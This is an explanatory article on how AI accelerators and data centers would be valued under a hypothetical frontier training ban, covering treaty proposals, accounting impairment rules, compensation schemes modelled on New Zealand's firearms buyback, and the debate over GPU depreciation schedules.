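# Valuing AI accelerators and data centers idled by a frontier training ban

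## What a frontier training ban would leave idle

A frontier training ban is a legal prohibition on training artificial intelligence (AI) models using more than a set amount of computation. It may apply to everyone, or to everyone outside one authorized project. No such ban is in force anywhere, so any estimate of its effect on the value of hardware rests on assumptions about what the law would allow. The effect still matters to investors and governments because companies have bought hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware and meant to use part of it for training that a ban would forbid.

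Most of that hardware consists of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An accelerator's value under a ban would depend on what else its owner could legally do with it. The published proposals differ considerably on this, though most would let owners keep their chips and continue earning money from them.

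### Training, inference and the hardware they share

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training produces a model by adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Inference means running an existing model, as when a chatbot answers a question. In a July 2025 report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forecast the electricity demand of training and inference separately. It expected training frontier models, the most capable of their day, to need 5-gigawatt data centers in 2028, and inference to need a broad network of data centers around the United States.

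An accelerator cluster consists of servers that each hold several chips, the racks that house them, networking equipment that connects the racks, and power and cooling systems. The networking matters most for telling training from inference. Training a large model spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which requires fast, expensive links. One server or a small group of servers can usually handle an inference request on its own.

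Training and inference use much the same arithmetic inside the chip, multiplying large grids of numbers, so the same accelerator usually does both jobs, although some companies also make chips for inference alone. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes tests in which a cap on the bandwidth between chips restricted training more than inference. The network is therefore the part of a cluster most specific to training. An owner who had to stop training would still have chips suited to inference, but might have overpaid for the cables and switches.

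### The MIRI draft as a specimen

The most detailed text to work from is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt AI development before it produces systems far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

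The MIRI draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The draft limits training runs by the total FLOP they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a regulator can also limit speed, in FLOP per second, and the draft does this for clusters. It measures their speed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, or 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a newer and faster chip counts as several.

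| Computation used | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Runs above this need approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling for further training of existing models | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling for any training run | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

The times for 16 chips are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed. The last column applies the same calculation to a very large data center and ignores the losses from coordinating so many chips.

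That column shows how little work the lawful training runs would give a frontier cluster. The biggest run the draft allows would occupy 100,000 H100s for an afternoon. The draft doesn't cap the number of runs, so in principle an owner could do one after another. But every run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques from an approved list. The coalition's technical body could also authorize larger runs for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An owner might get some of that work, but it would be rash to value a cluster as if it would be fully occupied.

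The ceiling is also below the amount of training compute that was already common when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* gives about 30 above 10^25, the first of which was GPT-4.

Companies could go on running all of these models and selling access to them, but could not overhaul them. The draft counts any new training of a model from before the agreement as "post-training" and limits it to the lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

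#### What the owner keeps

Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities. A large data center would stay where it is and remain privately owned, and it could do non-AI computing or permitted AI work such as running old models. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way.

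However, the chips' owners would have fewer rights over them than before. Governments would have to give the coalition's technical body 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the body would have to approve it. There would be a presumption of approval for sales among member countries and of denial for sales to anyone outside. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage or resell the components without express permission. A seller would therefore lose buyers outside the coalition and probably most of the scrap value.

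Other provisions would help owners. The draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, and it lets the coalition's governing council cap annual chip production. Accelerators normally lose value in part because better ones arrive. If better ones stopped arriving, an H100 would remain competitive for longer, which would offset some of the lost demand for training. This offset is hard to quantify because the draft contains no estimate of the size of any cap.

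A later ban might also leave the hardware with less permitted work, because AI models would be stronger by then. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for inference alone to speed up the creation of superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime of the same design, allows inference for the same reason. According to that paper, if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden workloads or by checking that chips ran only approved models, and the rule would have to cover even small clusters.

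### Proposals that keep frontier training going

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a quite different proposal. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, is built around "Plan A", which the group recommends rather than predicts. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and then the whole world pauses new training runs, probably under checks that allow only inference. Training resumes after long negotiations. Existing companies then train models in licensed and audited data centers, under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

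For the owner of a cluster, the main difference between a Plan A pause and the MIRI draft is how long training stops. MIRI's halt could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, in which case no chip in service on the first day would be used for frontier training again. A Plan A pause might end while some of the present stock still worked, so a buyer could reasonably pay a premium for the chance that training would resume. That premium would depend on the length of the negotiations, which nobody can know in advance.

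Plan A would also put conditions on ownership. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, resale would require permission, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States halt them. Its author guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the initial verification hardware at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. These are rough guesses from people who favor the plan, but even if they are several times too low, the inspections would cost owners far less than a long stop to training could. According to the same summary, the authors put the odds of Plan A or something like it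 happening at 5 to 20%.

Other proposals reserve frontier training for one international project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a body modeled on Intelsat, the organization that governments set up to run communications satellites. Member countries would ban all frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its data centers would be in the United States. There would still be demand for training hardware, but only from a single customer, and a company without a contract would be in much the same position as under a complete ban.

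### Three legal states for a chip

These proposals put hardware into one of three legal states, and the same accelerator can have a very different value in each.

An accelerator may be *free for any other use*, meaning that the law forbids training above the limit but otherwise leaves the owner alone, with no inspections or resale permits. In the MIRI draft, this category covers small clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Under a national law that policed only training runs, it would cover every data center. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has a milder proposal. Once automated AI research passed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power toward inference and new applications, or toward making that research safer.

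*Monitored permitted use only* is the normal state for large clusters under the MIRI draft, and for nearly all AI chips during the pause in Plan A. The owner may sell inference and other approved work under supervision. This state is feasible only if inspectors can tell what a data center is doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. Supervision might reduce performance as well as add paperwork. The MIRI draft would let the technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, their operating speed and their numerical precision. Strict limits could slow inference too, because the largest models need several chips working together even to answer a question.

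Finally, the law may require chips to be *powered off or destroyed*. Under the MIRI draft, operators must switch off hardware whenever the technical body concludes that it cannot verify how they are using that hardware. Scher and colleagues expect that chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until remote monitoring matures, and they think secure on-chip mechanisms could take another two to five years to develop. A temporary shutdown of that length could take up most of the few years in which a chip can earn revenue.

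Fewer proposals call for outright destruction. Scher and colleagues considered it for existing chips and concluded that the benefit was not clearly worth the cost, although the notes to a related version of the treaty at If Anyone Builds It mention that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the rules. Plan A would destroy only data centers built after the deal, and only if the deal collapsed. To make the threat believable, it puts America's new data centers in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival country could quickly move against them.

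Only hardware that is powered off or destroyed is fully idle. In either of the other legal states, a cluster loses one use but keeps the rest, and it may stay busy if enough customers want inference. A data center could also move between states, for instance by shutting down for its first months under a treaty and then reopening under inspection. Anyone pricing "idled" hardware therefore has to specify the legal state and how long it lasts.

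### Who would need a valuation

The owner needs a valuation to decide whether to keep a cluster running, sell it or switch it off. The owner's auditor has to judge whether the hardware's value in the company's accounts is still defensible. A lender that holds accelerators as security for a loan wants to know what they would sell for after a default. If transfer rules made the lender wait for approval and sell only to buyers in member countries, it should expect a lower price.

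A government might need a valuation to pay compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could bring chips into monitored facilities using the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays for it. Valuation is harder if the owner keeps both the chips and the right to run inference on them. The government can then argue that it has taken nothing, or only the part of the value that came from training, which the two sides would have to estimate. A joint international project might also want a valuation before buying chips that others could no longer use for training.

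### Cost, depreciation and book value

Company accounts are the natural place to start because they already assign a value to every server. Reading them requires knowing three accounting terms.

*Cost* is what the company paid to acquire an asset and make it ready for use, including delivery and installation. It does not change when market prices do. Companies can also record different costs for the same model of chip. MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s works out to about $31,000 each, whereas Astral Codex Ten gives $40,000.

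*Depreciation* is the share of that cost that the company charges as an expense in each year of the asset's useful life, the number of years over which the company spreads the cost in its accounts. Under the straight-line method, the charge is the same every year. Management sets the useful life by estimating how long the business will use the asset, so depreciation is based on a forecast rather than on measured wear.

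*Book value*, the figure on the balance sheet, is an asset's cost less all depreciation and write-downs to date. It can be well above or well below what a buyer would pay on the same day.

Suppose a company buys 16 H100s for $500,000 and depreciates them by $100,000 a year over five years. After two years, their book value is $300,000. If a ban then took effect, the chips would stay on the balance sheet at $300,000 until the company tested them for impairment, which is a write-down of an asset whose book value the company can no longer recover.

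## Choosing what kind of value to measure and on what date

An impairment test compares an asset's book value with another measure of its worth, and US and international accounting rules use different measures. Lenders, insurers and governments have their own preferred measures. The 16 H100s with a book value of $300,000 could therefore have several other correct values on the same day. A valuer has to choose a basis of value (the kind of value to measure) and a valuation date before looking up any price.

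### Six bases of value

| Basis | What it measures | Who mainly uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | Cost that the company has not yet charged as an expense | Investors and auditors |
| Fair value | Price in an orderly sale between market participants | Auditors, and buyers of whole businesses |
| Value in use | Future cash the present owner expects from the asset, discounted to today | Owners deciding whether to keep it, and auditors under international rules |
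| Orderly liquidation value | Price if the owner must sell but has time to find buyers | Lenders |
| Forced liquidation value | Price in a hurried sale, usually an auction | Lenders expecting a default, and bankruptcy trustees |
| Replacement cost | Cost today of equipment that does the same work | Insurers, and valuers of specialized equipment |

The International Accounting Standards Board's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* (IFRS 13) defines fair value as the price an owner would receive for an asset in an orderly transaction between market participants at the measurement date. Listed companies in most countries outside the United States follow the board's standards. The US standard, ASC 820, has essentially the same definition.

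The owner's plans do not affect fair value. A company that intends to keep its accelerators for years must still estimate what others would pay for them in the market where such hardware mainly trades. The owner must have access to that market, so under the MIRI draft a high price outside the coalition would not count if the transfer rules prevented a sale there. The IASB also requires a price under current market conditions, so a valuer cannot ignore a glut. If a ban led many owners to sell at once, last year's price would be irrelevant, even if every sale was orderly.

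Liquidation values suit a lender better, because a lender sells collateral only after the borrower defaults. Appraisers usually allow months for an orderly liquidation and much less time for a forced one. Transfer rules could make that difference larger. The MIRI draft has a 14-day notice period, so an appraiser who assumed an auction and delivery within a week would be assuming an illegal sale.

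Value in use depends on the owner. A company with a popular chatbot may earn more from a cluster than any outside buyer could, because it already has the model, the customers and the staff. After a ban, it may therefore prefer to keep hardware that looks overvalued when judged by market prices.

Replacement cost is the least useful basis here. The IASB accepts it as one way to estimate fair value when a specialized asset has no suitable market price. But the cost of rebuilding a training network is not evidence that anyone would still want one, so a valuer who started from that cost would have to make a deduction for the use lost to the ban.

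### Only lawful uses count toward fair value

A ban can reduce the fair value of unchanged hardware, because fair value depends on what a buyer could do with it. Valuers call the most profitable use open to a buyer the "highest and best use". Under ASC 820 and IFRS 13, that use must be physically possible, legally permissible and financially feasible. The IASB staff paper *Highest and best use* quotes the American standard that preceded ASC 820, under which valuers judged all three conditions at the measurement date.

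Valuers may presume that an asset's current use is its best use unless market or other factors suggest otherwise. A ban would be such a factor for a cluster that trains frontier models. The valuer would have to exclude frontier training and find the most profitable remaining use, which would probably be inference. That use must also give buyers an adequate return after they pay to convert the equipment, so the valuer would deduct the cost of refitting a training hall to serve customers.

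It is less clear whether a valuer may give any weight to the chance that training becomes legal again. The IASB considered a similar question about land and concluded that a use need not be legal at the measurement date but must not be legally prohibited. A valuer cannot price land in a protected area as a factory site if the government has prohibited development there. If the land is just not zoned for a factory, the valuer can assume a change of zoning if buyers would, allowing for the cost of getting permission and the risk of refusal.

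The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP resembles the protected area. The licensed data centers in Plan A are closer to the zoning case, since a buyer could hope to get a license. A temporary pause falls between the two. A valuer could reasonably assume no training income during the pause and include later income only to the extent that real buyers would pay for it. Competent valuers could still disagree, and their valuations of a new cluster might differ by a large amount.

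The IASB's rules leave restrictions that apply only to the present owner out of fair value, since a buyer would not be subject to them, but include them in value in use. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, only the international project could train frontier models. If the project was buying used chips, their fair value might reflect what it would pay, while their value in use to an outside company would reflect inference alone. A valuer would need evidence that the project was actually buying.

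Networking equipment needs separate treatment because installed switches and cables may contribute a lot to a working cluster but sell for little on their own. According to the IASB, scrap value is irrelevant in such cases, because the valuer assumes a buyer who has, or can get, the rest of the system. That assumption supports the value of a training network only while some buyer can lawfully use the network. Under a complete ban, any network capacity not needed for inference would be worth little more than the equipment would sell for on its own.

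### Impairment under US rules

Under ASC 360, the US standard for long-lived assets, companies test assets such as servers for impairment only when events suggest that they may not recover the assets' book value. Opportune's *Asset Impairment Questions and Answers for Long-Lived Assets* lists legislation that harms an asset group's operations as one such event. A frontier training ban would very likely qualify for any company with a large training cluster.

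Deloitte's *Overview of the Accounting and Reporting for Long-Lived Assets and Discontinued Operations* sets out the procedure for assets that a company means to go on using:

1. The company groups the hardware with other assets at the lowest level where cash flows are largely independent of those elsewhere in the business.
2. It adds up the cash it expects from using the group and eventually disposing of it, without discounting for time or risk.
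3. If the total is at least equal to the book value, the test ends and the company records no loss.
4. If the total is lower, the company estimates fair value and writes the assets down to it.

The cash flows in the second step are the company's own expectations, as PwC's *Asset impairments* explains, while the fair value in the fourth step reflects market participants' views. The forecast must cover the assets as they stand, without speculative improvements. Crowe's *6 questions on impairment of long-lived assets* says a company weighing several scenarios can use probability-weighted cash flows. This would suit a company facing a bill that might not pass or a pause of unknown length.

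The result of an impairment test can depend on how a company groups its assets. Suppose a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) runs many services on a shared pool of data centers. If it cannot separate their cash flows, it may test the pool as a whole, and strong income from the other services could hide the loss on a training cluster.

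The undiscounted total only determines whether the company goes on to measure a loss. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies notes that an asset can fail this test and still need no write-down if its fair value is above its book value.

In the US, reversing a write-down is "not permitted for assets held for use", according to the study guide AnalystNotes. If a company instead classifies hardware as held for sale, it skips the undiscounted test, stops depreciating the hardware and carries it at fair value less selling costs if that is below book value. If the price recovers before the sale, the company can record a gain up to the losses it has already taken. An owner that decided to sell its training cluster might therefore have to report a loss that it could have avoided by keeping the cluster.

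### Impairment under international rules

The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), or IAS 36, requires a company to check for signs of impairment at the end of each reporting period. These signs include harmful legal changes that have happened or will happen in the near future, so a law that had passed but was not yet in force could be enough to require an impairment test.

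The company then compares book value with the *recoverable amount*, which is the higher of the asset's value in use and its fair value less the costs of disposal. The higher figure applies on the assumption that an owner will keep or sell an asset, whichever pays better. If either figure is above book value, the company need not calculate the other. If both are below it, the company writes the asset down to the higher one.

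The IASB limits how optimistic the value-in-use estimate can be. Management must give more weight to outside evidence than to its own, and its detailed forecasts normally cannot run beyond five years. The discount rate must reflect current market assessments of the risks. Management must also value the asset in its present condition, so it cannot count income from an upgrade until the company has started paying for it. If auditors treated converting a training cluster to inference as an upgrade, the owner could not include the inference income in value in use until it had started paying for the conversion. A fair-value estimate could include that income, less the conversion cost, if buyers would do the same.

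International rules also make it harder to hide a weak cluster inside a large group. When an active market exists for an asset's output, the company must test that asset separately, even if it uses all the output itself. A cluster's output is computing time, which companies rent out by the hour. If auditors accept that this rental market is active, a company would have to test a cluster on its own, using its best estimate of arm's-length prices instead of the price one division charges another.

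### An example with 16 H100s

In this example, the 16 H100s have a book value of $300,000 and three years of useful life left when a ban takes effect. They can still run inference. The owner expects no resale value at the end and uses a discount rate of 10%. A buyer would pay $260,000 today, and selling would cost $10,000. All these figures except the book value are invented, and the table shows two levels of income.

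| | $110,000 a year | $95,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted cash over three years | $330,000 | $285,000 |
| Value in use at 10% | $273,600 | $236,300 |
| Fair value less disposal costs | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| US write-down | none | $40,000 |
| International write-down | $26,400 | $50,000 |

With income of $110,000 a year, the chips pass the US test because their total expected income of $330,000 is more than the $300,000 recorded in the accounts. They fail the international test because they are worth only $273,600 to the owner if kept, after discounting future income, and $250,000 if sold, after selling costs. The US accounts would still show $300,000 for chips that would sell for $260,000.

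Under the US rules, a small change in the forecast can also trigger a large write-off. At exactly $100,000 a year, the undiscounted total equals book value and the company records no loss, but if the forecast falls by a dollar, it has to write off $40,000. When an American company reports no impairment after a ban, an investor therefore learns only that management expects undiscounted cash flows to cover the book value.

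The two systems also differ if the law changes. Suppose the government repeals the ban after one year and the chips' recoverable amount rises to $240,000. In the $110,000 case, a company under international rules would by then have depreciated the chips to $182,400. It could reverse part of the earlier loss, but only up to the $200,000 book value the chips would have had without any impairment, so it would record a gain of $17,600. An American company that had written its chips down could record no gain until it sold them.

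### Hardware that is idle for a time

A treaty might require a data center to shut down until inspectors can monitor it. Under US accounting rules, a company cannot treat a temporarily idled asset as abandoned. The hardware remains "held and used", and the company applies the same undiscounted test, counting no income for the shutdown period. According to Deloitte, even assets that an owner intends to abandon stay in this category until the owner disposes of them.

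Even a short shutdown can be expensive when hardware has a short life. If the 16 chips stood idle for the first of their three remaining years and cost $10,000 to store, they would need to earn $155,000 in each of the other two years to pass the US test.

IAS 36 lists an asset becoming idle as a sign of impairment, so a shutdown would require the owner to estimate the recoverable amount. Under IAS 16, straight-line depreciation continues while an asset is idle, so the book value of a switched-off cluster would keep falling even if its owner expected to restart it in perfect condition.

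### Before the announcement, after it, or when the law takes effect

Prices would begin to move before a ban took effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 16 chips would sell for $320,000 if nobody expected a ban and for $260,000 once a ban was certain. When the government announces its plan, buyers think it has an even chance of becoming law, so they offer $290,000. By the day before the law takes effect, the ban is certain and the price is already $260,000.

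A valuer who compared prices just before and just after the announcement would find a loss of $30,000, half the true effect. Comparing prices on the last day before the ban took effect and the first day under it would show no loss. The valuer would find the full $60,000 loss only by starting from the price before anyone expected a ban.

The right date depends on the purpose. Company accounts use the value on the reporting date, which reflects whatever market participants know by then, including rumors of a ban. A lender needs an estimate for the date it might have to sell. For compensation, a price from before the announcement is usually the best starting point. A ban may also take effect on more than one date. The treaty notes at If Anyone Builds It mention a staged alternative, in which data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared and centralized in the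 first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30.

#### Leaving out the effect of the measure itself

Expropriation law, which governs the state's taking of private property, has long faced this problem. If a government announces that it will take a piece of land, the price may collapse before the valuation date. Compensation at the collapsed price would let the government reduce what it owes by threatening to take property. The usual principle is therefore that compensation ignores any loss of value caused by the measure itself, and investment treaties often contain a clause to that effect.

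When the owner keeps part of the property, valuers often use the *before-and-after method*. They value the whole property as if the measure did not exist, then value what the owner has left, and subtract. The method suits a chip that can no longer train frontier models but can still run inference. In the example, the owner's loss is $320,000 less $260,000, or $60,000.

Accelerators complicate the method because they lose value quickly even without a ban. If two years passed between the announcement and the ban, the owner should not be able to claim for the chips' ordinary aging over that time. Both values should therefore refer to the same day, with the "before" value estimating what the chips would have fetched that day without the ban. The valuer could start from the last undisturbed price and adjust it for normal decline. A government would also have to decide how to treat gains. If the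 same treaty restricted new chips and so kept old ones competitive, the "after" value would be higher and the owner's loss smaller.

The before-and-after method measures a loss but does not establish that anyone must pay for it, and a regulatory ban may create no right to compensation. A government might still choose to pay, for example to win the industry's cooperation.

### Late purchases, cut-off dates and price lists

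If a government did pay, using book value would have the advantage that auditors had already checked the figures, but it would reward companies for buying late. Suppose one company bought 16 H100s for $500,000 two years before the ban and another paid the same price a month before it. On five-year depreciation, their book values would be $300,000 and about $492,000. The second company would get about $192,000 more, even if newer chips had made both sets worth much the same to a buyer.

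If a company knew in advance that compensation would equal book value, it could buy hardware at little risk while a ban was under debate. It would keep the chips if the ban failed and get most of its money back if the ban passed. Payments would also depend on the useful life that each company had chosen for its accounts. Companies would recover all their spending on unfinished data centers, because they do not start depreciating such assets until they enter service. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) puts hyperscalers' construction in progress at more than $100 billion.

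A cut-off date deals with the timing problem by limiting claims to items people owned or had ordered before a certain day. When the United Kingdom banned certain rapid-firing rifles in 2019, owners could claim only if they had owned the rifle, or had a contract to buy it, before June 20, 2018, according to the National Rifle Association (UK)'s *Surrender of MARS and Lever Release rifles under OWA 2019*. A published price list sets the amount, so everyone with the same item in the same condition gets the same payment, whatever they paid for it.

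#### New Zealand's firearms buyback

New Zealand used both tools when it banned most semi-automatic firearms after the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 15, 2019. Under the New Zealand Government's *Arms (Prohibited Firearms, Magazines, and Parts) Amendment Regulations 2019* (2019), the police commissioner set a base price for each model, reflecting its value immediately before March 10, so neither the shootings nor the law could affect the price. The commissioner had to consider retail and online prices and advice from industry specialists. Owners received a percentage of the base price that depended on condition. The last column below, in New Zealand dollars, comes from the New Zealand Gazette's *Prohibited Firearms Buy-Back Price List* (2019).

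| Condition | Firearms | Magazines and parts | Payment for a rifle with a $3,000 base price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or near-new | 95% | 70% | $2,850 |
| Used | 70% | 70% | $2,100 |
| Poor | 25% | 25% | $750 |

New Zealand set the cut-off at 3 p.m. on March 21 for firearms that an emergency order reclassified that day, and at April 12 for everything else. People who had arranged a lawful import before April 12 could also claim. The government excluded business interruption and other economic losses. Owners could pay $120 for an individual decision if they thought an item was rare, or that modifications had raised its value at least 30% above the list price.

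Under separate rules, dealers could recover what they had paid for new stock, plus freight, but they first had to take reasonable steps to limit their losses, such as canceling orders or returning goods to suppliers. A similar duty would matter for accelerators, because a company might have large orders outstanding on the day of a ban.

In New Zealand, owners of some firearms could have them converted instead of surrendering them. The state paid up to $300 for a gunsmith to make the weapon permanently legal, and the owner kept it. TheLawyerMag reports that the police collected 60,297 firearms and modified another 5,630. Conversion is the closest parallel to refitting a training cluster for inference, which might cost a government much less than buying the chips.

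The scheme had to be changed while it was running. In November 2019, police announced that officers could ask for proof of ownership or purchase, and that payments for large quantities of parts and magazines would take account of how much exceeded personal use (New Zealand Police, 2019). For a second buyback, the New Zealand Gazette again used values from immediately before the announcement, this time November 12, 2019.

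A price list should be easier to write for accelerators than for firearms, because a few standard models account for much of the AI hardware in use, while New Zealand's firearms list had hundreds of entries. Grading would be harder, since a chip's condition depends on its hours of use and fault record, which an inspector cannot see from the outside. New Zealand could keep its March prices through an amnesty that ended on December 20, but accelerators can lose a good deal of value in nine months, so a government would need either a short claims period or a price that fell each month on a published schedule.

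## Book value and the dispute over six-year depreciation

Most large owners of accelerators use straight-line depreciation over five or six years for their servers, whatever happens in the market. Since late 2025, investors have argued over whether that is too slow. The argument began over company profits, but it also matters for a frontier training ban, because a slower schedule would leave more book value on an owner's balance sheet when the ban took effect.

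### How six years became the norm

Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until January 2020, when it moved to four. According to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, conventional processors were improving more slowly by then, and Amazon had a wide enough range of customers to keep renting out old machines. Amazon extended the period to five years in 2022 and six in 2024. Other companies made similar changes, some going directly from four years to six.

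| Company | Change in server life | Effective | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | July 2022 | Operating income up $3.7 billion (forecast) |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years | January 2023 | Expenses down $20 million |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | January 2023 | Depreciation down $3.9 billion |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | January 2024 | Operating income up about $3.2 billion |
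| Amazon (some equipment) | 6 to 5 years | January 2025 | Depreciation up $1.4 billion |
| Meta (most equipment) | 5 to 5.5 years | January 2025 | Depreciation down $2.9 billion |

*The Useful Life Question* (Parker) gives the history of the Microsoft and Alphabet changes, and *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the history of CoreWeave's.

When Amazon and Alphabet extended the useful lives of their servers, many of their data centers still ran mostly on CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, therefore doubts that anyone specifically decided to extend the lives of GPUs. The companies made a broad assumption about servers and kept applying it as GPUs became a larger part of the fleet. She thinks critics should ask why the companies did not revisit the assumption.

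CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out accelerators, so it cannot justify six-year depreciation by citing a fleet of ordinary servers. Its switch to six years reduced depreciation expense by only $20 million in 2023, which suggests that it owned little equipment at the time, and the H100 had only just come onto the market. The policy therefore cannot originally have been based on much experience with the chips it now covers.

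#### Amazon and Meta part ways

On January 1, 2025, Amazon cut the estimated life of some servers and networking equipment back to five years, while Meta lengthened its estimates. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributes the cut to faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning." Amazon had expected the change to reduce 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion, according to Parker. By the end of the year, the extra depreciation came to $1.4 billion, including the effect on equipment bought during the year. Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024.

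Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the resulting increase in 2025 net income at $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. When Meta announced the change, The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) put the expected saving at almost 4% of estimated pre-tax profit.

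Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, regards this divergence as the most important evidence in the debate. Two companies with similar hardware assessed the same technology in the same quarter and reached opposite conclusions. He infers that their reported profits differ because companies have discretion in estimating useful life.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, points out that different replacement plans can justify different useful lives for the same equipment. Amazon rents computing power to customers who may insist on recent chips, while Meta uses its chips for its own services and can keep an old one on undemanding work for as long as it likes. The difference between their schedules therefore doesn't prove that either company is wrong, but it does show that an outsider can learn little about a chip from one company's schedule.

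#### The 2026 change was to buildings

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the useful lives of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, starting with the fiscal year that began that month. It expected the change to add almost nothing to that year's operating income. The larger effect was on reported capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets. The longer lives mean that more of Microsoft's future data center leases will count as operating leases, which the company excludes from capital expenditure. As a result, its capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 became about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not otherwise changed.

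Sean reviewed the latest annual reports in October 2026 and found that Microsoft depreciates servers over two to six years and Alphabet generally over six. Neither stated a recent change. Some smaller GPU clouds are more cautious. theCUBE Research gives four years for Nebius and five for Lambda in 2025.

### Burry's $176 billion

The dispute became public in November 2025 through posts by Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash. He accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of understating depreciation, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." He argued that Nvidia's rapid product cycle gives its hardware an economic life of only two to three years. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits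 by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

The basic method is to calculate depreciation on the companies' schedules, calculate it again on a two-to-three-year life, and take the difference. As a simplified example of how the difference builds up, suppose a company starts with no hardware, buys $120 billion of it at the start of every year, and never sells any.

| Year | Charge on six years | Charge on three years | Difference |
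|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $120 billion | $60 billion |
| 4 | $80 billion | $120 billion | $40 billion |
| 5 | $100 billion | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 | $120 billion | $120 billion | none |

The longer schedule raises profits only while the fleet is young or growing. By the sixth year, the company charges $120 billion in depreciation on either schedule. But its hardware has a book value $180 billion higher on the six-year schedule than on the three-year one, and this difference lasts as long as the company keeps buying at the same rate. An investor in 2026 would worry mainly about profits, but the $180 billion should matter more to anyone planning for a ban, because if the shorter life is the right one, the company has already lost that money and has yet to report it.

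Microsoft's 2022 change hints at this reversal. The company expected $1.1 billion of its $3.7 billion benefit in the first quarter, probably because more of its old servers would reach four years of age as the year went on. Those servers would have incurred no further depreciation under the old schedule but still did under the new one.

In the simplified case, the understatement over the first three years is $120 billion, the same as one year's purchases. Burry's $176 billion would correspond to purchases of about $176 billion a year by all five companies together. Microsoft alone reported capital expenditures of $41 billion for the quarter to June 2026. About two-thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, which is a rate of nearly $110 billion a year. If hardware is worthless after three years, Burry's total now looks low. Parker reasonably declines to endorse the total without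 a model that links each year's purchases to each company's depreciation schedule, but the weakest part of Burry's argument is the two-to-three-year hardware life it assumes.

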